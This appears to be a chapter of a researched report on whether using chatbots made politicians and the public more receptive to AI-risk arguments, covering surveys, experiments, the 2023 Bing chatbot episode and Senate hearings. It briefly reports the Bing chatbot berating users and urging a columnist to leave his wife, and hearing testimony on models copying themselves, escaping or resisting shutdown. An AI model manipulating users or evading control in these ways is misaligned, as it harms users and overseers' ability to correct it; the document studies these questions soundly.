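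Hatz and colleagues' regressions do not test whether officials felt better informed in 2023, after anyone had been able to try ChatGPT for half a year. In their discussion, they conclude that the surge of national and state attention had "not yet translated into greater confidence or preparedness" among local officials. If direct experience with chatbots had quickly made politicians feel competent to govern AI, one would expect a clearer improvement.

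How informed people feel is a poor measure of how much they know. Someone who has never thought about how AI might affect hiring or policing can feel ready to make decisions about it, and may feel less ready after reading a good briefing. People could therefore have learned something even if their confidence did not change. Factual questions would be a better test, but Hatz and colleagues asked none. Such questions could cover, for example, whether developers write a chatbot's answers in advance or whether they can explain why it gave a particular one.

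In 2023, several states passed laws that created working groups or task forces to study AI, review how it was being used or develop a framework for regulating it. These laws are some indirect evidence that legislators recognized they didn't yet know enough to write detailed rules, though they may also have been postponing a difficult decision.

Parinandi says that lawmakers in both parties also found it difficult to know what the public wanted on AI, and knew only partly what the companies wanted. He thinks this is why they struggled to develop a coherent approach. A legislator could understand the technology well and still not know whether voters would reward a law that slowed it down.

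### Congressional offices and chatbots

There is much less survey evidence on members of Congress and their aides. *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey in which 57 percent of House and Senate staffers favored a "reasonable combination" of federal and state regulation over a single federal mandate.

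That result bears on a current dispute in Washington, where the House passed a measure in 2025 to block state AI regulation but Congress as a whole did not adopt it. The question was about who should regulate, and an aide could choose the combination out of fear of AI, loyalty to the states or distrust of Congress. The answers therefore don't measure how aides see the risks, and with no earlier survey to compare them with, they can't show any change since ChatGPT.

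There is better evidence that staffers use chatbots at work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (August 2026) described members and aides across Congress using AI to write speeches and news releases, sort constituent mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. These tasks are the main ways an office takes in and sends out information. A chatbot may now summarize a voter's letter about AI and help write the question a senator asks an AI executive.

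Nobody quoted in the story had counted the users. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wrote that "most staff use it", but this was her impression, and she was defending her own office at the time. The POPVOX Foundation, which helps legislatures and their staff with technology, called the state of AI in Congress "really mixed" in an interview with the American Enterprise Institute. Members run their own offices and decide how far to use AI there, so their comfort with the technology also affects what their staff may try.

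Local government seems to be similar. *What Municipalities Really Want*, by Croce and Siddiki, reports on a short survey of 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages. It finds that many of their governments already use consumer AI tools. The survey is too small to give a reliable percentage, but it suggests that use has spread well beyond large cities with technology departments.

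Congressional aides who use chatbots for work they used to do by hand can compare the results with their own, though how much they learn depends on how carefully they check. Luna was defending her office because one of her staffers had pasted a chatbot's answer, with the time stamp still attached, into the public record of the annual defense bill.

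## How using a chatbot changes the way a risk argument is heard

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports the best experiment on how using AI affects people's fears about it. Participants who had just used ChatGPT were about ten percentage points less likely than others to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT made warnings easier to communicate, but it doesn't refute it, because someone can find an argument easier to follow and still worry less about its conclusion. To accept the argument about loss of control, people must first accept simpler claims, such as that machines with broad abilities can exist and that developers don't fully determine what their systems do. Using a chatbot might make those claims seem obvious, but it might also convince the user that AI is a handy and fairly harmless office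 tool.

Direct use could help a risk argument in four ways, each of which answers a different objection.

### A working system and the charge of science fiction

The 2018 Lords committee left general AI out of its inquiry because it saw so little progress towards it. People warning about AI risk found this hard to answer with reasoning alone. A peer who now asks a chatbot to explain fishing quotas, and then to argue the opposite case, sees a machine hold a sensible conversation on a subject nobody prepared it for. Advocates no longer have to ask the peer to imagine such a machine, so their argument is one step shorter and can start with how capable the next ones will be.

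Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010) suggests why that step might matter. In their theory, an event is distant if it is far away in time or space, happens to other people, or is hypothetical. People think about distant events abstractly and about close ones in concrete detail. In 2018 an uncontrollable machine was distant in nearly all of these senses. ChatGPT made capable machines much less hypothetical, but people may still expect AI to affect mainly others. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, cites a Pew survey in which roughly three quarters of employed adults thought AI would greatly affect workers in general, but only about a third thought it would greatly affect their own jobs.

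*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes two randomized experiments in which personalized stories written by an AI program made policy risks feel closer to participants. One experiment concerned science funding and the other the cybersecurity of satellites, with a target of 300 participants in each group. For comparison, some participants read an expert's text, and others used the same program for something irrelevant, such as imagining that they met a celebrity. Because this last group also used the AI program, and neither experiment concerned AI risk, the results can't show whether using a chatbot makes AI risk feel closer.

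A working chatbot also changes which examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples of it. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, is more often the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in the third position, but 105 people chose the first for most of the letters, because it is easier to think of words that begin with a letter than words that have it third.

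People who once thought of films when they heard about powerful AI can now recall a product. Easily recalled examples make an outcome seem more likely, whether it is good or bad. Depending on whether someone remembers a chatbot insulting a user or writing forty decent letters to constituents, either misbehavior or usefulness will seem more likely.

A working chatbot also doesn't prove that superintelligence is possible. A skeptic who used to say that no such machine existed can reply that the chatbot only predicts text. The advocate then also needs to argue where the technology is heading.

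### One program that does many jobs

Before ChatGPT, politicians mostly encountered AI as separate tools. The local officials in Horowitz and Kahn's survey judged eleven uses one by one, and the European Commission based its draft law on the intended purposes of AI systems. A politician could reasonably object that a program for sorting job applications would never do anything else. That objection is harder to make in an office where everyone uses the same chatbot for different tasks.

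The Washington Examiner reported in April 2025 that a Senate committee staffer used ChatGPT to summarize agency reports of 40 or 50 pages and to turn raw data into tables, a job that took 30 seconds instead of 15 minutes. Colin Raby, a former AI specialist for Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, found AI especially useful for turning flyers into calendar invitations and documents into talking points. When he first arrived in the office, no staffer had a ChatGPT account. By 2025 he thought about two-thirds of the staffers he had worked with used one daily. Other offices had told their staff not to use it, so people in the same building had very different experiences of AI.

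Seeing a chatbot do many kinds of tasks probably helps most with understanding arguments about misuse. A staffer who has watched one program write both a fundraising letter and code can easily infer that it could also write a fraudulent letter or malicious code.

Using a chatbot does less to support the argument about loss of control, because that argument concerns systems that pursue goals for long periods without supervision. A chatbot waits for the next request, so it looks like the opposite of such a system, however many subjects it covers. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and caused several incidents in 2026, are a much closer match. The evidence that a chatbot's breadth changes anyone's view of risk is also only anecdotal. The staffers in the *Washington Examiner* talked about saving time, and none mentioned becoming more worried.

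### Invented facts and the Bing chatbot

Chatbots give their users reasons to doubt the common assumption that software does what its programmers told it to do, and that any fault is a mistake somebody can find and correct. Under that assumption, loss of control is a problem like a badly built bridge, and the remedy is to hire better engineers. Chatbots state false facts fluently, because a model that predicts plausible text can produce a plausible falsehood when it lacks the correct information. No programmer wrote the falsehood, so there is no line of code to correct. Developers use further training and written instructions to influence a model's answers, and they test the results, but they can't test every possible conversation.

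The best-known example is the chatbot Microsoft built into a new version of its search engine, Bing. Microsoft opened a limited preview on 7 February 2023, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Why is Microsoft limiting Bing chatbot to only five questions per session?* The chatbot ran partly on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large language model. Microsoft (2023) later wrote that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the model's public release in March.

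Within days, users were publishing strange conversations. In *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*, Newman quotes a reply that accused a user of trying to deceive and annoy the chatbot and ended with "I have been a good Bing." Kevin Roose, a columnist for *The New York Times*, published a long conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The chatbot also made more ordinary mistakes. Fortune (2023) mentioned wrong financial calculations and failures on basic questions about the current year. Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior* describes a single answer its writer received, which said both that the football player Patrick Mahomes had won one Super Bowl and that he had won two.

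Microsoft's explanation arguably supports the risk argument better than the insults do. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company thought very long sessions could confuse the model, and admitted it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. Microsoft then limited users to 50 chats a day and five per session, as OnMSFT's *Major quality improvement coming to the new Bing this week* (2023) reported.

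Microsoft, one of the world's largest software companies, learned from its customers how its Bing chatbot behaved in long conversations. This is good evidence that developers can't fully predict what a model will do. But Microsoft shortened the conversations within two weeks, and the chatbot had no way to prevent this, so the episode isn't evidence that developers can't stop a model. The argument for loss of control also needs the claim that a more capable system could evade correction, and nothing in the Bing conversations demonstrated that ability. The hostile replies may even have misled people, because they suggest a machine with feelings and a grudge, which the argument doesn't require.

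We also can't learn much about direct use from the Bing episode, because access to the preview was limited and most people who knew about the strange replies had read about them. People who encounter a chatbot's faults themselves may draw narrower conclusions. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a study in which participants first used chatbots as usual and then with warnings that appeared during use. In the second phase they rated the answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots showed no corresponding change. The two ratings covered different periods, so the warnings may not account for the whole drop. Still, people can evidently come to doubt a chatbot's answers without changing their view of the technology.

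Politicians can also interpret a chatbot's fault as support for what they already believe. At a hearing in April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz held up a poster that his staff had made with ChatGPT. It showed one future in which the United States led in exploring the Moon and another in which China did. According to the *Washington Examiner*, Cruz complained that the American flag was too small, and his staff replied that it was difficult to get a bigger one. This is a small example of an AI system not doing what its users want. Cruz said the fault might underline the need to win the race for AI, which had also been his theme in 2016.

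### Successive versions and the pace of progress

Repeated use could also weaken a politician's objection that dangerous AI is decades away. Someone who tried ChatGPT when it came out could give the same task to GPT-4 less than four months later and compare the results. Anyone who gives speeches can tell which of two drafts is better, without having to trust the tests behind a chart of scores.

Ordinary use of a chatbot hides much of the progress in AI. Once a chatbot can write an acceptable thank-you letter, a letter from a far better model will seem much the same. The improvement shows up in harder work, such as long programs or mathematical proofs, which few legislators ever request. Hardly anyone saves old answers for comparison. Even when users notice the improvement, it does not settle whether progress will continue or whether it will produce systems that nobody can control.

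Polls give little support to the idea that people generally become more worried as they watch AI products improve. In Pew's surveys, Americans' overall concern about AI stayed flat from 2023 to 2026, although the models improved greatly and many more people used them. Politicians may react differently from the public, and a few heavy users in Congress may have become alarmed by watching this progress, but there is no good evidence for or against this.

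### Why experience hides rare failures

All four mechanisms depend on people learning about danger from experience, but people often learn the wrong lesson when the danger is rare. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed this in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They offered the same gambles to two groups of people. One group read a description of the odds. The other could learn the odds only by clicking buttons on a screen and seeing the outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making a choice that counted.

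In one problem, participants could either lose 3 points for certain or accept a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The gamble attracted 36 percent of those who read the odds and 72 percent of those who learned from experience.

Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. It arises partly because participants typically clicked only about 15 times in total, so many never saw the large loss or saw it less often than its odds would predict. They also gave more weight to recent outcomes. People who learn from experience therefore tend to act as if rare events were rarer than they are, while people who read the odds often give rare events too much weight.

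Chatbot users learn about failures in the same way as the people who clicked the buttons. Suppose each use has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure. Someone who uses the chatbot twice every working day for a year, or about 500 times, has about a 61 percent chance (0.999 to the power 500) of never seeing one. If all 650 members of the House of Commons did this, they would see about 325 failures in total, but about 394 members would see none.

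A member can also calculate how much a clean record should reassure her. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the chatbot fails once in 1,000 uses and that it never fails. A chatbot with that failure rate has a 61 percent chance of getting through 500 uses without a failure. After 500 such uses, the probability that it does fail should therefore drop from 50 percent to 0.61 / (0.61 + 1), or about 38 percent. A year of trouble-free use is rather weak evidence that the failure doesn't exist, though it would probably make most people feel much safer than it should.

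Real failures aren't independent, which can make personal experience an even worse guide to risk. Bing's strange replies were concentrated in long sessions, so someone who asked three questions at a time could have used it for months without seeing one. If future systems could cause a disaster that happens only once, even complete records of how people use today's systems wouldn't include it.

Until ChatGPT, politicians could learn about dangerous general AI only from descriptions. Using ChatGPT added direct experience, and if the laboratory results carry over, that experience should lead them to give more weight to common faults and less to catastrophes. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) is consistent with the part about common faults. The 300 ChatGPT users in its survey tended to agree that they were concerned about inaccurate information, misuse of their personal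 data and not understanding what AI can do. But the laboratory results are only an analogy, because the odds in Hertwig's gambles were fixed and people could have learned them by clicking for longer, while nobody knows the odds of losing control of AI.

### The unimpressed user

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a staffer who told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She heard similar views fairly often while briefing UK parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. Most of the people she met had used chatbots a little, for simple tasks. Those who had asked one to write a speech in their own style were often surprised by the result, but even that didn't give them a sense of what much more capable AI would mean.

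This is one campaigner's account of the people who agreed to meet her, so it can't show how common such views are in Parliament. But the staffer's judgment was reasonable given what he or she had seen. It also leaves an advocate worse off, in one respect, than in 2018. Politicians then had no experience of general AI to weigh against a warning about it, whereas the staffer had seen mediocre results. Someone who pictures a program that can't write a decent chicken recipe may find the warning that AI could escape human control more absurd than someone who has never used AI.

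First impressions can also be hard to correct. Tversky and Kahneman described this as anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median estimate was 25 percent, and when it stopped at 65, the median was 45 percent. People knew that the wheel had nothing to do with the question, but they still adjusted too little from its number. A first session with a chatbot is relevant to what AI can do, so it may anchor people even more strongly. Someone who gave up on ChatGPT after catching it inventing a quotation in early 2023 will probably raise their opinion on hearing that newer models are better, but not by enough.

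Free versions make the problem worse. For more than a year after March 2023, ChatGPT's subscribers could use GPT-4, while people with free accounts mostly had the older GPT-3.5. Few people paid. In April and May 2023, the pollster YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they had used ChatGPT, to recruit for an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues. About 82 percent had never used it, and 2.5 percent had a paid account, or about one in seven of those who had used it. The share was no higher two years later in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, where 12.8 percent of users had ChatGPT Plus, a paid subscription. In April 2023 the US House of Representatives, which has 435 voting members, issued 40 Plus licenses to interested offices.

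When people disagreed in 2023 about what AI could do, many were describing different products. An advocate who used GPT-4 every day and a legislator who had tried the free version twice could both be reporting their experience accurately. Staged demonstrations in legislatures are partly an attempt to close this gap in experience. The idea that a weak first version lowers people's later expectations of AI is an inference from general psychology, and no study seems to have measured the effect.

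### Surveys of people who use AI

In surveys, people who use AI are generally less worried about it. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes, including fake election recordings, losing one's job and conscious robots. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. Using a tool such as ChatGPT was associated with a concern score 0.26 points lower, almost the same as the difference between men and women (0.27), and with support for further AI development 0.86 points higher. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but users seem to differ from non-users more in enthusiasm than in worry.

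As with Horowitz and Kahn's local officials, optimists may simply use AI more. Palm and colleagues removed some of this problem by adjusting for trust in science, attitudes to innovation, education, party and several other characteristics. But these adjustments can't remove the effect of what people thought of AI before they tried it, since someone who finds chatbots sinister is unlikely to start using one.

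*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports that most of the non-users in its survey had negative opinions of both AI's capabilities and its impact, while casual and proficient users overwhelmingly had positive ones. Users often reported a good experience with AI, but non-users mostly reported no experience with it, so their dislike must have come from somewhere else and may well have been why they stayed away. Only 6.5 percent of participants were non-users, a much smaller share than Pew finds among American adults, so they may have been unusually determined to avoid the technology.

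### Experiments that assign use

Haslberger and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomized experiment. In July 2023, they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, encouraged 504 chosen at random to use ChatGPT for three tasks, and told the other 537 not to use it. Participants improved a rude and misspelled email about a dispute at work, judged two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage. Then they answered questions about AI. The table shows how many people in the group told not to use ChatGPT agreed with each statement, and how agreement differed in the group encouraged to use it.

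| Statement | Agreed without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |
| Government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |

The 95 percent interval for the threat question runs from roughly −16 to −4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The effect was similar for men and women. It appeared larger among people with a university degree, which most national legislators have, but that difference was not statistically significant. Using ChatGPT didn't change how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to technology.

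One explanation is that people like a tool that has just helped them, and then judge its risks more leniently. Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson found this pattern with other technologies in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). For example, people who received information about the benefits of nuclear power tended to lower their estimates of its risks, although the information didn't mention the risks. This would explain how getting a chatbot's help with an email could affect someone's opinion about whether AI threatens humanity, even though the help isn't evidence either way.

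The experiment can't show how a first encounter with a chatbot affects people, because everyone in it already had a ChatGPT account. Thirty percent used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 23 percent said they never used it. Haslberger and colleagues think a "wow" effect would be smaller in this group than among complete novices. The survey took about 28 minutes, and its tasks showed ChatGPT at its most useful. Participants had no particular reason to hold a long, strange conversation or to try something that would have shown them the limits of the developers' control, and they gave their opinions immediately after the tasks. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) also reports the researchers' caution that the results reflect the AI of mid-2023.

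In another experiment, described in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and randomly exposed half of them to ChatGPT. ChatGPT reduced the average time by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023), concern and excitement about AI both rose temporarily.

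The two experiments measured different attitudes, so they don't necessarily conflict. Noy and Zhang's participants watched a program do part of the work they were paid for. They may have been both worried about their jobs and impressed by the program, and neither feeling implies a belief that AI threatens humanity. Noy and Zhang's result does suggest that the task matters. A legislator who sees a chatbot draft a respectable amendment may react more strongly than one who asks it for a recipe, though the same result suggests the feeling may not last.

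People can also want government to act without feeling threatened. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT raised support for government-provided training by 0.21 points on a five-point scale and lowered support for limits on AI. Haslberger and colleagues interpret the increased support for training as concern for other workers. An advocate who wants help for people who lose their jobs might therefore find chatbot users easier to persuade, but the experiment gives no reason to expect the same for an advocate who wants restrictions on AI.

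### Which mechanisms have evidence

The best-supported effect of using a chatbot works against risk arguments. A randomized experiment found that using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. Surveys suggest the same, and laboratory research on rare events gives a reason to expect it. If using ChatGPT had the same effect on Americans, their concern about AI rose in 2023 despite their own use of it.

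Using a chatbot should help risk arguments most convincingly by answering the charge of science fiction, mainly because that charge rested on a factual claim. A politician can no longer say that no machine converses sensibly on general subjects. This plausibly makes people more receptive to the rest of the argument, but there is no proof of this yet. The Bing episode showed that a developer could be surprised by its own product, but the one relevant study of users suggests that they learn to distrust answers without changing their overall trust in chatbots. Only anecdotes suggest that users come to appreciate the breadth of AI's abilities. There is no direct evidence that they notice its pace of improvement, and the trend in the polls is flat.

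The existing experiments also measure how worried people are after using a chatbot but never present them with a risk argument, so they can't show whether chatbot use changes how people respond to one. A better experiment would have some legislative staffers use a current paid model on a hard task from their own work, others use a weak model on a trivial task, and a third group use nothing. All three groups would then hear the same argument about loss of control and say which steps they accepted.

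## Hearings, demonstrations and expert warnings

Members of Congress were using ChatGPT in official business within two months of its release. On 26 January 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a 168-word House resolution that ChatGPT had written. According to his office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told ChatGPT that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for a comprehensive resolution urging Congress to focus on AI. Roll Call's *Democratic House members use ChatGPT to write resolution and speech* (2023) reported that another Democrat, Jake Auchincloss, used ChatGPT for a floor speech the same week.

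In Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), Lieu said that the text ChatGPT wrote "looks like any other resolution". Resolutions follow a fixed pattern, so writing one was easy for a language model, but every colleague could judge the result. Lieu is a poor example of a politician whose views ChatGPT changed. He has a degree in computer science, and ForkLog quotes him as "terrified by AI, especially uncontrolled and unregulated". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023) records that the House sent his resolution to its science committee the day he introduced it. ProPublica's *H.RES.66* (2023) lists no later action.

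The House administration introduced staffers to ChatGPT more systematically. It issued the first 40 ChatGPT Plus licenses in April 2023, and more than 200 staffers from about 150 offices then joined its AI Advisory Group, according to written testimony by Clocker (2024), a House administrator. A briefing document from the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) gives the number of offices as just over 120. Staffers got the paid product for free and in return regularly reported its successes and failures, which administrators summarized for the whole House. The reports required staffers to write down mistakes that an ordinary user might forget.

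In June 2023, the House's chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, told offices that they could use only the paid version of ChatGPT, and only for research and evaluation. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that she cited the paid version's privacy features. In December, administrators were still discussing whether to permit ChatGPT in routine work.

### The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened his subcommittee's first hearing on AI by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice, warning that technology was outpacing regulation. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he had also asked ChatGPT why it chose those themes,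 and its answer cited his record on consumer protection and civil rights. Blumenthal called this "apparent reasoning" impressive. "Apparent" was the right word, because a chatbot's explanation of its own answer is also generated text and may not describe how it produced the answer.

The recording showed that anyone with cheap tools could make a senator appear to say something he had not said. Blumenthal asked what would have happened if the text had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership. The demonstration made that danger easy to grasp, but it did not illustrate loss of control, because the software had done exactly what he asked. Blumenthal said the new systems were "no longer fantasies of science fiction", but the dangers he went on to list were disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment and fraud, and his biggest nightmare was the loss of jobs.

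Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He didn't know whether it would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, pointed out that the public had used AI for years in features such as autocorrect, but thought the new tools felt tangible because of their interface and output. These remarks are direct evidence that public familiarity with AI put it on the Senate's agenda.

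The main witness was Sam Altman of OpenAI. Blumenthal read him a line Altman had written years before, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman responded about jobs, saying he was optimistic and describing GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and another witness, then objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, but didn't describe any of them.

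A senator quoted Altman's warning about extinction but took it to be about employment, and Altman did little to correct the misreading. He may have thought the full argument too strange for the occasion, or he may not have wanted to discuss his company's products in those terms. Either way, the senators heard that the danger was large but didn't hear the reasoning behind that claim.

Altman was much more specific about regulation. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and demanded two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the license. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.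 Loss of control therefore came up as one of the things to test for, without any explanation of why a model would try to escape.

Other senators asked Altman which systems should need a license. He told Jon Ossoff that the amount of computation used in training would be the easiest threshold, but that he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He told Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for future systems but that existing models did not need it. Lindsey Graham compared licensing to the rules for nuclear power plants and was astonished that IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, saw no need for a new agency.

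Several senators had tried chatbots before the hearing and described the results. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks, recognized it as a version of an existing song, and questioned Altman about paying artists. Amy Klobuchar and her staff asked for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Minnesota. The chatbot sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street, and she asked about election misinformation. Hirono's staff had a chatbot write a speech in her style, and she joked that it was good enough to make her wonder why she needed her staff.

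All three senators went from their own test to an immediate harm, and none connected the test with loss of control. This is a small sample of people with legislation to promote, but it fits the idea that direct use mainly brings common faults to mind. Near the end, Marcus remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the emphasis on current risks had been appropriate but asked for time on more capable systems too. Hawley's running list of harms covered jobs, privacy, elections, and manipulation of behavior and opinions.

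Even the little that senators heard about extinction could fail to reach people who weren't at the hearing. The law and lobbying firm Akin Gump (2023) summarized it senator by senator the same day. The firm reported Blumenthal's quotation about the end of humanity as a question about job losses, and Kennedy's scenario as "What reforms would you implement?"

### Warnings from researchers and company heads

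Two prominent warnings had appeared by the time of the hearing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years, signed it, but so did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential researchers in the field, and Stuart Russell, co-author of its standard textbook.

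The letter's specific demand led Hawley to ask witnesses about it under oath in May, including Altman of OpenAI. Hawley described the letter as a call to stop any further AI development and asked whether the signatories were right. Marcus, one of about 27,000 signatories by his count, corrected him, saying it covered only systems beyond GPT-4. Marcus cared more about delaying public release until somebody outside the company had checked a system's safety. Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, but he objected to a fixed-length pause and asked what would happen when the six months were over.

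On 1 May, *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared computing's highest award with Bengio for work on neural networks that led to large language models. He said he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Politicians who had dismissed Musk as an alarmist outsider would have had trouble dismissing Hinton. He was one of the most eminent computer scientists, and the Lords committee of 2018 had relied on computer scientists for its view that general AI was remote.

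On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the shortest warning, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Representative Ted Lieu. The statement didn't explain how AI might cause extinction or call for a particular law, so people who disagreed about both could sign it. The argument leading from chatbots to human extinction was no easier to follow, but politicians who couldn't reproduce it could now cite the signatories. People who brief legislators have relied on the statement since.

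### The same subcommittee ten weeks later

On 25 July Blumenthal's subcommittee met again, with Amodei, Bengio and Russell as witnesses. The hearing record, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), begins with Blumenthal recalling that the cloned voice had "deeply frightened" many people. He said the word he kept hearing about AI, in Connecticut and elsewhere, was "scary". However much he told people about cures for diseases, he said, their attention stayed on the science-fiction image of an out-of-control machine that copied itself or created pandemic viruses.

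That image can't have come from the May recording, because nothing in it got out of control. People must have got it from films or from that spring's warnings. Blumenthal told the witnesses that their written testimony reinforced those fears, spoke of "potentially even human extinction", and said the future was "not science fiction or fantasy". He wanted the government to research ways to counter systems that might, for example, resist being turned off. In May, he had taken a sentence about humanity's survival to be about jobs.

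Amodei's testimony concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had found that existing AI could fill in some of the steps in producing one that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and he expected that AI might fill in all of them within two or three years. Bengio said that he and other leading researchers had cut their estimates of how long machines would take to reach human-level intelligence from decades or centuries to as little as a few years. Russell explained why AI is hard to control. Designers of earlier systems could give them the wrong objective, as King Midas did with his wish, but nobody knows what objectives large language models have. He recommended a kill switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and mandatory recalls of systems that violate the rules.

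Much of the questioning followed these themes, including how to detect a rogue AI and whether companies should give away powerful models. Blumenthal sometimes went further than the evidence, as when he suggested that everyone agreed superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio answered that it could also take a couple of decades. Yet Blumenthal found the idea of a model spreading like a virus "a bit like science fiction", and he did not expect anyone to pause.

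The change was less visible in his colleagues. Hawley's nightmare was that one, two or three corporations would control AI. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2023) emphasized big technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad. Klobuchar was again most interested in elections.

ChatGPT was available throughout the ten weeks between the hearings, so its release can't explain the difference between them. The extinction statement and the choice of witnesses are more likely explanations. But senators choose their witnesses, and Blumenthal may have invited these three because he was already worried, which makes the comparison less reliable. He had talked with Altman privately before the May hearing.

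The July hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year (Crowell, *The Future is Here*, 2023). By September Blumenthal and Hawley had a joint outline for legislation. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal said at their third hearing, on 12 September (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). The first Senate AI Insight Forum took place the next day (Miller, *Transcript*, 2023). The forums were private meetings of executives, researchers and advocates, convened by Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader. He held nine by the end of the year. One of the last, on 6 December, was called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

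In 2018, Lord Clement-Jones had to assure the House of Lords that his committee did not belong to Elon Musk's school of thought on AI. In May 2023, Sam Altman told Senator Cory Booker that when he and others founded OpenAI, the possibility of general AI had been "very outside the Overton Window". By December, the Senate majority leader was using the word "doomsday" in an official invitation.

### Simulations for state lawmakers

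Others later used Blumenthal's method. ChatGPT prompted two Bay Area software engineers, Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, to found CivAI, a non-profit that shows officials how AI can be misused. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a session for California legislative staffers in May 2025. The presenters used public AI tools and personal information from sources such as LinkedIn to make fraudulent emails, compromising fake images and scandalous news stories about real people. Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic assemblyman, let them copy his face and voice and found the copies "strikingly accurate". Another simulation generated false reports that polling stations had closed because of threats.

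The presentation makes the danger personal, which may be why it impresses people. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, showed it to election officials in the state's 15 counties, and more people told him they now really got it. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he said. These accounts come from an enthusiastic presenter and a volunteer. Nobody seems to have checked what audiences still believed a month later, or whether legislators who attended voted differently from those who didn't.

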